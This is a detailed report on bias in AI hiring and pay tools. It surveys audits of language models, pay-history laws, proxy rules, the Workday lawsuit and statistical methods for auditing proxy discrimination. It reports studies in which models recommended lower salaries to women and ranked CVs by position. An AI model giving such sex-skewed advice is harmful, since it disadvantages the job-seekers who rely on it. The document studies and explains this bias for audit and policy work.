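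Real CVs are also messier than invented ones. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised CVs posted on Reddit, models picked the better-qualified applicant 9 percentage points less often on average than they did with invented CVs.

The way an employer sets up the task can affect a model's choice more than a candidate's name does. Roy and colleagues asked four models to choose the stronger of two CVs. All four picked the stronger CV more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer that hid names but submitted CVs in alphabetical order by surname could therefore still let surnames influence the result.

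Commercial screening products add their own instructions, cut-offs and data processing to a model, and a recruiter may override the result. The audits described here tested models directly, so they can't show whether a particular product discriminates, such as Workday's screening software, which is now the subject of a US discrimination lawsuit. Developers have also replaced many of the tested models.

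### A model can favour women for interviews and men for pay

Fewer studies have tested what models suggest people should earn. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent models 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. In the main experiment, four models advised job-seekers who were identical except for a first name and pronouns that indicated their sex. All four suggested higher salaries for men. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915) and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594).

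The models also ranked 25 things to negotiate for. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although no request mentioned children or preferences.

Gao and colleagues also tested three of the four models on screening. Llama 3.3 70B called back women more often than men, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear difference. All three suggested higher pay for men. The tasks differ, since the models act for an employer in screening and for an applicant in the pay task, but a model that shows no clear gender difference in screening can evidently still show one in pay.

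Older models show the same split. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they rated women as more hireable than men, yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended paying women less. With all industries combined, the gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) sent each of four versions of ChatGPT 98,800 requests to recommend an opening salary offer, some from the employer's side and some from the employee's. The employee's sex made a statistically significant difference in all four versions. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was too inconsistent to trust with the task.

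Chatbots' salary advice to job-seekers matters for pay-history bans because most bans let employers ask what an applicant expects to earn. If the underpaid analyst asks a chatbot what salary to request and it suggests less than it would to a man, she may give the employer that lower figure. She could avoid this by leaving her name and sex out of the question, if nothing else she wrote revealed that she is a woman.

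### Models trained on past outcomes

When a firm trains a model on its own records, errors in the labels can do more harm than gaps in the data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this by adding both kinds of flaw to well-known datasets. They trained models without the protected attribute and checked the predictions against unaltered records.

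In one test, the researchers removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they left everyone in but changed some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones, for instance by recording high-earning women as low earners. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model recognised a truly good outcome in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. The second column shows how often the permitted inputs were enough to distinguish a member of one group from a member of the other.

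| Good outcome and protected attribute | Group identified from permitted inputs | Gap with original data | Gap with whole group missing | Gap with 20% of good outcomes falsified | Gap with all falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, sex | 93% | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Low local crime rate, race | 98% | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Good credit risk, age | 79% | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| No reoffending, race | 69% | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
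| Having a job, race | 68% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Leaving people out of the training data mostly made little difference. In the income data, removing 80 percent of the women widened the gap only from 8 to 9 points. Falsifying one in five of the high-earning women's records did as much damage as leaving women out completely. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when a group's labels are somewhat biased, leaving the group out of training may serve it better than including it, but most of the differences behind that suggestion are small compared with the variation between training runs.

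They removed the inputs that best predicted the protected attribute, one at a time, while also falsifying labels, so they did not test proxies on their own. False labels widened the gap less as more of these inputs were removed. Where the permitted inputs revealed little about race, as in the employment data, even falsifying every good outcome widened the gap by only 4 points. Removing inputs can therefore protect a group when the labels are biased against it, as is likely when the labels are salaries that past employers set too low.

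Removing sex from a model's inputs can also hurt women. In 2022 Stephanie Kelley, Anton Ovchinnikov and colleagues simulated different anti-discrimination laws using data from an international consumer lender. Prohibiting the use of sex substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profits. Women in the data repaid more reliably than men, and a model without sex as an input reflected this difference less. Letting the model estimate applicants' sex reduced the discrimination.

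This result is compatible with the one from the damaged datasets. Data on borrowers' sex helped the lending model predict that women were better risks, while clues to a person's sex in the damaged income data helped the income model reproduce false records about women. A firm that doesn't know which situation it is in can't tell in advance whether removing sex from its data will help.

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had given up on a CV-scoring tool it had built, which learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the tool treat those terms neutrally but could not be sure that it had no other way of sorting applicants by sex. In 2022 Vox reported that Amazon was developing another tool to predict which applicants would succeed.

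Facebook, now Meta, let advertisers upload a list of people and found similar users for them to target. After a civil-rights settlement in 2019, it offered a version for housing, job and credit ads, called special ad audiences, that did not use sex or age. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues uploaded lists made up mostly of one sex or age group to both versions, and both returned audiences skewed to nearly the same degree. Under another settlement in 2022, Meta withdrew special ad audiences and agreed to compare who sees a housing ad with who was eligible to see it, and to reduce the difference.

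### Whether pay tools estimate past pay

A firm could use software to estimate an applicant's past pay from her last job title, employer and location. There appears to be no documented case of a pay-setting product that does this. The documented tools are similar in some respects, but they estimate something other than past pay or use information about the firm's current employees.

Salary benchmarks are the most common of these tools. In a survey of SHRM members, 87.6 percent said they used them to set pay. *What's My Employee Worth?* describes a benchmark tool from the largest American payroll company, which serves about 650,000 firms. A manager types in a job title and sees salary figures based on the payroll company's records. The study found that access to the tool affects what firms pay.

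Managers use such a tool to look up the job they want to fill. If a manager looked up the analyst's previous job instead, the tool would suggest the usual $60,000, and an offer based on that figure would be better for her than one based on her real salary.

The ADP Research Institute, the research arm of the payroll company ADP, built a model that predicts pay from a job title alone. It built the model to demonstrate how benchmarks work, and no ADP product uses it. Like a benchmark, the model predicts only what a job usually pays.

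Other software does set pay for individuals. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* reports on an audit of 500 companies that sell AI tools for managing workers, and suggests that employers in health care, customer service, logistics and retail use automated monitoring to calculate individual wages. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, these calculations usually come as rules and thresholds inside scheduling, timekeeping and payroll software rather than as a separate product, so outsiders are unlikely to notice them. But the calculations apply to current staff, whose pay the employer already knows.

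Nobody seems to have repeated Barach and Horton's experiment with an AI system in place of the employer. A researcher could ask a model to make offers to the same applicants with and without their past salaries, and measure how closely the offers tracked those salaries when they were hidden. This would show how much of a person's past pay a model can recover from the rest of the file, which researchers could not learn about human employers from the wage data.

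## What the law restricts: inputs, proxies or outcomes

Laws on automated decisions about people restrict inputs, proxies or outcomes. An input rule forbids the decision-maker to use a named item, such as sex or past pay. A proxy rule restricts the use of items that stand in for a protected attribute. An outcome rule limits differences in results between groups, or requires someone to test for them, without restricting which inputs are used.

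In the earlier salary example, the model that used sex breaks an input rule. The model retrained without sex complies, but it marks people down for a certificate held mostly by women, which a proxy rule might prohibit. An outcome rule would apply to the average gap between men and women. Deleting sex left a small gap in men's favour, and Pope and Sydnor's method left a small one in women's. Whether either result complies depends on how large a gap the rule allows and whether it also protects men.

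American employment law has long restricted both inputs and outcomes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people differently because of race or sex (disparate treatment). It also forbids practices that look neutral but disadvantage a group (disparate impact), unless the employer can show that they are job-related and necessary to the business.

### The case for naming inputs

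Input rules are easy to state and enforce. A pay-history ban can be written in one sentence, and an employer can obey most of it by deleting a question from a form. An applicant who is asked the question anyway knows that the employer broke the law. Enforcing an outcome rule requires data on many applicants, a statistical test, and an answer to the employer's claim that the job justifies a gap between groups.

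Many people also value equal treatment for its own sake, and think an employer or insurer should not judge a woman by the average for women, even if that average is accurate. The European Court of Justice took this view of car insurance. The principle applies less clearly to pay-history bans, because past pay is a fact about the individual, but supporters of the bans can argue that one employer's pay decision should not affect what the next employer pays.

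Privacy is another reason to restrict inputs. A firm that never collects an item can't leak it or find another use for it. About half of the workers Agan and colleagues surveyed were fundamentally uncomfortable answering questions about past pay, so a ban benefits them by sparing them those questions, even if their offers stay the same.

Violations of a ban on an input are harder for applicants to notice when employers use software, because applicants hear an interviewer's question but don't see a model's inputs. A regulator could ask for the list of inputs, which is still much easier than testing outcomes. But an input with another label can still contain an estimate of past pay.

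### Does an estimate of past pay count as pay history?

Suppose a program reads the analyst's CV, estimates from her last employer and job title that she earned $54,000, and proposes a salary 10 percent higher. The employer never asked what she earned, and nobody disclosed it.

The pay-history laws of California, New York City and the EU do not mention estimates, so whether estimating an applicant's past pay is legal depends on how an agency or court reads them. California restricts seeking pay history and relying on it, and the EU directive restricts attempts to obtain it. New York City's law defines an inquiry as a question or statement to the applicant or a past employer, or a search of public records, made to find out the applicant's pay history.

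On a narrow reading, an estimate of someone's past pay is not pay history. An employer whose program works only from the CV has not questioned anyone or searched any records, so it has made no inquiry as New York City defines one. If the analyst had earned $60,000, the employer would have relied on a number that was never her pay. Recruiters have also always known roughly what various jobs pay, and they could not obey a ban on knowing it.

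A broader reading starts from the purpose of these laws, which is to stop past pay from setting future pay. A program built to predict each applicant's old salary has little use except to base new pay on it, and the more accurate the predictions are, the less it matters that they are estimates.

California's 2025 rules on automated employment decisions lend the broader reading some support. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) explains that a test or puzzle game may be an unlawful medical inquiry if it elicits information about a disability. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the provisions on criminal records treat inquiring through an automated system as one form of prohibited consideration. In both cases, an employer can make an inquiry through software. But the salary program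 only processes what the applicant has already supplied, whereas a puzzle game gets new information from her. The rules also interpret the state's civil rights law, while the pay-history ban is part of the state's Labor Code.

Whether a pay-history ban covers a program would probably also depend on how the program works. If a vendor looks up an applicant's real salary in a payroll database, the employer is seeking it through an agent. If a program displays an "estimated current salary", it leaves a record that the employer was trying to learn the applicant's pay. A rule against seeking or relying on pay history is harder to apply to a model trained on salaries from before the ban, because the model never estimates what any one applicant earned.

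Equal-pay law could still apply to all three. Californian employers can't defend a pay gap by citing actual past pay, and an estimate of it would be an even weaker defense. A legislature could remove the uncertainty by defining pay history to include estimates of an individual's past pay, but it would need to exempt ordinary salary benchmarks.

### Rules against proxies

Illinois is one of the few places that name a proxy in a statute. Its *Public Act 103-0804*, in force since January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". Many American cities are segregated, so a zip code can reveal a lot about an applicant's race. Read literally, the clause covers human recruiters as well as AI systems.

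The clause doesn't restrict other clues to race, including street names, schools and the applicant's name, and it doesn't define "proxy". An employer might say that it uses postal codes to estimate commuting time. A recruiter can at least explain whether she used a postal code for that purpose or as a clue to race, but in a trained model, the weight on the postal code may reflect both.

The same act covers part of this gap with an outcome rule, which forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class in hiring, promotion, or the terms of employment. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. In May 2026, the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) announced draft rules on when and how to give that notice. The department temporarily withdrew them in June, according to Seyfarth's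 *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), but the act stayed in force.

California defined proxies more generally. SHRM's *California's Proposed Regulation on Automated Decision-Making* reported that an early draft of the state's rules covered any neutral characteristic "correlated with" a protected one. That would have included almost every characteristic, as Yang and Dobbie's court data showed. The final version, quoted in DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026), requires a characteristic or category to be "closely correlated" with a protected one.

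The narrower definition is workable, but it fits single items better than combinations. In the Singaporean CV study, models needed several clues together to identify an applicant's sex. An employer could argue that no single clue is closely correlated with sex and that the definition does not mention combinations.

In California, an employer may use an item that meets the definition of a proxy unless doing so discriminates, as *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* (Ward, 2025) explains for the state's chamber of commerce. California's proxy rule therefore depends on an outcome rule, and the definition mainly helps employers identify what to check for discrimination.

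A stricter rule would soon exclude ordinary qualifications. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, the plaintiffs suing Workday say that employment gaps can reflect disability, years of experience can stand in for age, and an applicant's college may correlate with race. Removing all of this information would leave employers with little of the CV to assess.

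### Rules about outcomes and testing

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law sets no standard for the audit's result, so employers can keep using a tool that favours one group by a wide margin once they have published the figures, although other discrimination laws still apply.

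In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, and the students found only 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may still have been complying, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. This gives an employer that expects an embarrassing audit a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

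The law provides for fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But an audit published by the state comptroller in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city also relied largely on complaints, and people seldom complain about software they don't know an employer has used.

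Colorado's 2024 AI act went further, but it never took effect. It would have required firms to take steps to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess those systems' effects. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and in May the governor signed a replacement. The new law drops both the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

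The remaining protection is mostly a right to information. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, pay, loans, insurance and several other matters. Firms must tell people that they use it. If the decision goes against someone, the firm has 30 days to explain the software's role and how to find out what categories of personal data it used. The person can ask for a review by someone with the authority to overrule the software, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

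People can also have factual errors in their data corrected, but not predictions or scores. If software in Colorado misread the old job title on the analyst's CV, she could insist on a correction, but not if it read the title correctly and then estimated her old salary $6,000 too low. She might not even learn of the estimate, because the firm need only disclose the types, categories and sources of data.

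Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Colorado's existing discrimination law still applies to automated decisions, however, and a court would divide liability between developer and user according to their relative fault (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). Neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Both therefore have a reason to test the software, even though the new law no longer requires it. In California the incentive is more explicit, because evidence of bias testing can help an employer defend itself (Fox Rothschild, *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination*, 2025). Employers there must also keep the data from automated decisions for at least four years.

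### The federal retreat and the Workday case

The states' rules matter more now because the federal government has stopped supporting disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing the impact of hiring software. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they now have to find the money, lawyers and evidence themselves.

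In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's software screened him out because of his race, age and disability. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's personnel software. The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

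Judge Lin has mostly ruled for the applicants so far. She rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, though HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held that it doesn't. She also kept the California law claims in the case, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

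In its latest filings, on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that employers made the decisions, that each employer switched on and configured the features separately, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

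That comparison proves little, since most job applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. A better test is whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, where the features were on. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contain no ages. More than three years after Mobley sued, the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

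### Checking outcomes while ignoring protected attributes

The missing ages are an example of a more general problem. A firm that never records a protected attribute can't use it directly, but its results are also hard to check by group. American lenders, for instance, must record applicants' race and sex for mortgages but generally may not ask about them for other loans. Researchers studying those other loans often have to guess race from surnames and addresses, which makes their estimates of any racial gap less reliable.

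An employer that has data on results by race can break the law by acting on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that discarding the results because of race was itself disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

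Title VII also forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. If a court treated a hiring model's scores as test scores, an employer could not copy the race-specific cut-offs of Oregon's child welfare tool. Pope and Sydnor's method is easier to defend, because it uses the protected attribute only in training. Still, a rejected man could argue that his score fell because the firm wanted to help women.

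Illinois considered addressing this conflict. An earlier version of its bill (LegiScan, *IL HB3773*) stated that employers could still use predictive analytics "to support the inclusion of diverse candidates", but the enacted text has no such clause. An Illinois employer whose model has a discriminatory effect must therefore fix it without being told which corrections are legally safe.

An employer's legal position depends partly on when it acts. The Court said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. By the same reasoning, a firm that compares several models before launch and picks an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups is in a safer position than one that changes people's scores afterwards. When the first firm chooses its model, it has not yet made a decision about any applicant, so nobody loses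 a result they already had.

EU data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion and health, though not sex or age. Article 10 of the AI Act makes a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. They may use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

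As passed in 2024, the exception covers companies that develop these systems but not employers that use them. An employer may be the only one that knows who applied and whom it hired, so the exception leaves out much of the evidence. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to users and to AI systems that are not high-risk. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Goodwin notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act.

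The Act also requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, but Ceccon and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which biases count or how much effort is enough. Where the exception does not apply, a firm that wants to check for ethnic bias may need applicants' explicit consent, which people who need the job may not feel free to refuse.

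## Testing for proxy use before and after deployment

A firm that removes an input from a model still has to check whether the removal changed anything. It can run five tests before launch and then repeat them on live decisions. The tests need different data and can give conflicting results for the same model.

### Predicting the removed input from the rest

The simplest test is to train a second model to guess the removed input from the remaining inputs. For sex, the auditor can measure how often the model, given one woman and one man, rates the woman as more likely to be female, as Gillis did with mortgage data. Random guessing would score 50 percent. For past pay, the auditor would measure how close the guesses come to the real figure.

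The auditor needs to know the removed input for at least a sample of people. Staff records usually show sex, and application files from before a pay-history ban may show past pay.

An average can hide a rare trait that strongly predicts group membership. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) simulated a trait that 1 percent of people had. In one version, 92 percent of those people belonged to a group that made up a fifth of the population. The ranking measure was still only 51 percent, because not having the trait revealed almost nothing about everyone else. A model could still mark down the few people who had it, as Amazon's tool did with graduates of two women's colleges.

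Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, instead looks for the value of each input at which a group is most concentrated, and asks how much that value raises the odds of belonging to the group. The certificate in the earlier pay example raises the odds that someone is a woman by a factor of 4, since 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men hold it. If B is the factor at which an auditor calls an input a proxy, and π is the group's share of the population, the input qualifies when the group's share among people with some value reaches

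Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

If B is 19, that share is 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent. A flat 95 percent rule would require evidence about 32 times as strong for the smaller group.

On a public census dataset, this method identified China, India and Vietnam as birthplaces that indicate Asian-Pacific ancestry. A standard average measure ranked the United States above all three.

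Testing inputs one at a time can miss how much they reveal about sex in combination. The certificate's factor of 4 is far below 19, yet ten traits like it restored almost the whole pay gap. Having just three of them multiplies the odds by 64. The auditor therefore also has to test how well all the inputs together predict sex.

Even if a model's inputs perfectly predict the protected group, the model may not use that information. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) describes a model with three inputs, one of which reveals the group. If the outcome depends only on the other two, a model can give the revealing input a weight of zero. Accurate prediction of the group is therefore a reason to test the model further, but not enough to reject it.

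### Checking whether the scores reveal it

An auditor can also try to guess each person's sex from the model's scores alone. This requires only the scores and each person's actual sex, so an outsider can do it without seeing the model's inputs.

In the pay example, the model that used sex scored every man above every woman, so comparing a man's score with a woman's revealed which was which 100 percent of the time. After the firm deleted the sex variable, this fell to 80 percent. It would also be 80 percent under Pope and Sydnor's method, which trains with sex and ignores it when scoring, but women would then score higher than men on average. The test detects that scores differ by sex but can't show whether the difference comes from a proxy or a real qualification.

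For past pay, the auditor would check how closely proposed salaries follow past salaries that the model was never given, much as Sinha did with wage data. Here too, some correlation would remain even if the model used no proxies.

Scores can also hide proxy use when two influences cancel out. Suppose a model adds up two test results, and men usually do well on one and women equally well on the other. Sex can't be predicted from the totals, even though the model treats the two results as interchangeable when only one may matter for the job. To detect this, Mougan Navarro uses Shapley values, which divide each score among the inputs that produced it, and trains a second model to guess the group from those shares. In one set of comparisons, the second model ranked people from two racial groups correctly 60 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when the groups were random.

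Dividing a score among its inputs is unreliable when the inputs overlap. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two inputs are strongly correlated and about equally important, an audit of one model is no better than a coin flip at showing which matters more. Two auditors could train the same type of model on the same data with different random numbers and reach opposite conclusions about whether it relies on a proxy. The paper recommends averaging over many retrained models, but that average describes the training method rather than the single model the firm deploys.

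### Comparing results by group

The most direct test is to run the model on the same applicants with and without the input and compare the people each version selects. Suppose a model chooses 480 people to interview from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the input is sex. The last row shows a version corrected for proxies, for instance by Pope and Sydnor's method.

| Version | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio of women's rate to men's | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
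|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the input | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 12 points | 6.3 |
| Input dropped | 280 | 200 | 0.71 | 8 points | 4.2 |
| Proxy influence corrected | 250 | 230 | 0.92 | 2 points | 1.0 |

If women and men had the same chance of selection, a gap of more than two standard errors would arise only about one time in 20. Dropping sex removed a third of the original gap. Correcting for proxies removed another half, the part that had remained because other inputs stood in for sex.

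Chance could explain the remaining 2-point gap, but the figures also fit a true gap of almost 6 points. Even 2,000 applicants aren't enough to show that a model has no gap.

The firm should also count the individual decisions that changed, because the totals can hide them. Dropping sex gave women 20 more places, but the two versions may give different results for many more than 20 people.

This comparison measures how much the removal changed but not whether the remaining gap reflects a real difference in qualifications. It also requires both versions of the model, which a firm that buys its software usually doesn't have.

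#### The four-fifths rule

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another term for disparate impact. The ratios of 0.60 and 0.71 fail this rule of thumb, and 0.92 passes.

Passing the four-fifths test is weak evidence that a model has no adverse impact. If the model selected 266 men and 214 women, the ratio would be just above 0.80, but the gap would be 2.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Under the regulations, a difference that passes the test can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

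The ratio also depends on how many people the model selects. If it passed 990 of the 1,000 men and 800 of the 1,000 women, the ratio would be 0.81, even though the model would reject women at 20 times the rate of men. In small groups, the rule can flag differences that may be due to chance. An employer that picks 5 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women has a ratio of 0.60, but the gap between the two selection rates is less than one standard error. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule can produce large errors in both directions.

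The EEOC has deleted its 2023 AI guidance, *Title VII and AI*, and plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, it has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports a planned effective date of January 2027 and notes that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Comparing selection rates will be just as useful to a firm whatever the EEOC decides.

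### When nobody recorded sex or race

First names usually indicate an applicant's sex, but race is harder to infer. American auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For each racial group, they multiply two numbers:

share of people with that surname who belong to the group × share of the group's members who live in that area

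They then scale the results so that the probabilities for all groups add to 1. Suppose 40 percent of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant is Black then rises from 40 to 67 percent. A newer version of the method also uses first names.

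Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked the newer version on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Its label matched the voter's own report for 74 percent of those it labelled Black and 86 percent of those it labelled white. It labelled about a third of Black voters as white.

If such errors were random, they would make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model selects 28 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.71. With those error rates and only two groups, an auditor would see rates of about 27 and 22 percent, a ratio of 0.82. The model would seem to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails.

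In real data, errors in estimated race are not random, and they can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to typical car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters by self-reported race, and $3.42 higher by estimated race. The race estimates and the premiums both depend on address, so they are linked even among people of the same race. Adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions reduced both gaps, but the one based on estimated race was still about 30 percent too high. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the unadjusted gaps were slightly smaller with estimated race than with self-reported race.

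The same problem can affect other clues to race. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) uses occupation, among other things, to estimate race in an audit of incomes, and warns that such items may affect income directly. An auditor could then mistake a difference between occupations for a difference between races. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data, also concludes that poor proxies can lead to under- or overestimates of bias, so a firm can't assume that its estimate errs on the safe side.

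The firm could measure these errors in its own data by asking a sample of applicants their race. It could ask after the decision and keep the answers from recruiters.

### Changing one item and rescoring

An auditor can change one item in a file and score it again, as in the CV studies. The auditor doesn't need to know anyone's sex or race, or see inside the model. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests hiring software this way using only the model's answers to queries, though the software in the experiment was a simple stand-in trained on public data.

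Whether adding a qualification raises or lowers a prediction can help reveal proxy use. In the pay example, adding the certificate, a useful qualification, lowers the predicted salary by $1,600 if the firm only deletes sex from the model, but raises it by $2,000 if the firm uses Pope and Sydnor's method. The models differ in this way even though sex can be inferred equally well from either one's scores.

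The auditor needs to know how much the item ought to matter to judge such a result. Wu and Xiao (2026) built a task with a known right answer in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*. Four language models ranked simulated patients, using some items that correlated with a protected group. Wu and Xiao compared the models with the true rule and with a standard statistical method that learned from the same examples.

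When the group-linked items had no predictive value, the language models still relied on them, while the statistical method did not. When the items did become predictive, the models' reliance on them rose far less than it should have. Items displayed with naturally ordered labels also had more influence than items with arbitrary ones. Ranking accuracy did not consistently follow these changes, so a firm monitoring only accuracy could have missed them. A changed decision therefore shows that an item influences the model's decisions, but not whether that influence is too large.

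Changing one item at a time works badly when many weak clues indicate the same characteristic. In the pay example, a woman might have eight of the ten traits, and the model might be flexible enough to combine them. Together, those traits make it almost certain that she is a woman, so her predicted pay includes nearly the whole $6,000 penalty. Removing one trait other than the certificate raises the prediction by only about $22, because the remaining traits still identify her as a woman. To expose the penalty, an auditor has to change several traits together while avoiding combinations that no real applicant would have.

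### Searching for an equally accurate model

If the model has a gap, the firm can look for a model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap. American law gives it a reason to look. A firm can lose a disparate-impact case even after justifying its practice if the plaintiff shows that an alternative would serve the firm equally well with less effect on the group (*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, 2024). According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), some courts have expected the firm itself to make a "reasonable search".

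Such alternatives often exist because training is partly random. Choosing different training examples or processing them in a different order produces a slightly different model. For *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues retrained models about 4 million times on public credit, employment and mortgage data. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percent between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent.

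Critics of this legal duty object that a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues developed a statistical rule for when to stop, based on an upper limit for how much one more model is likely to help. In their tests, additional models brought almost no improvement after about the first 60, and sometimes after fewer than 10. Computing for all 4 million models cost about $165, but the training samples contained only 3,000 people each. Larger commercial datasets would cost more to train on and probably produce less variation among models, so a search might achieve less.

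Part of any improvement may also be luck. Suppose a firm trains 60 models that all have a true gap of 8 points, and tests each on a different set of 2,000 applicants. The best would typically show a gap of less than 4 points by chance. The firm should therefore test its chosen model again on applicants whose data weren't used to choose it.

A search among alternative models requires training data, information about which groups applicants belong to, and the ability to retrain the model, so usually only the developer can do it. The search can reduce a gap between groups without showing what caused it, and the chosen model may still use proxies whose effects cancel out. It may also be unfair to individuals, because an applicant rejected by one model might have been accepted by another equally accurate one.

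### Repeating the tests on live decisions

Test results from before launch can go out of date. Different people may apply, an employer may change the cut-off, or a vendor may retrain the model. A firm can detect some of these changes immediately by comparing new applicants' files with the training data.

Testing after deployment can't immediately detect a change in what makes someone good at the job. Mougan Navarro points out that firms usually don't have true outcomes when a model scores new cases. An employer may wait months to learn how its hires perform, and it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

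Early results are also too noisy to support firm conclusions. If the first 200 applicants include 100 men and 100 women, and the model selects 28 men and 20 women, the gap is the same 8 points as before but only 1.3 standard errors. The firm should combine several months of decisions before concluding that there is no problem. But if it checks every week and reacts to each large gap, it will eventually get a false alarm.

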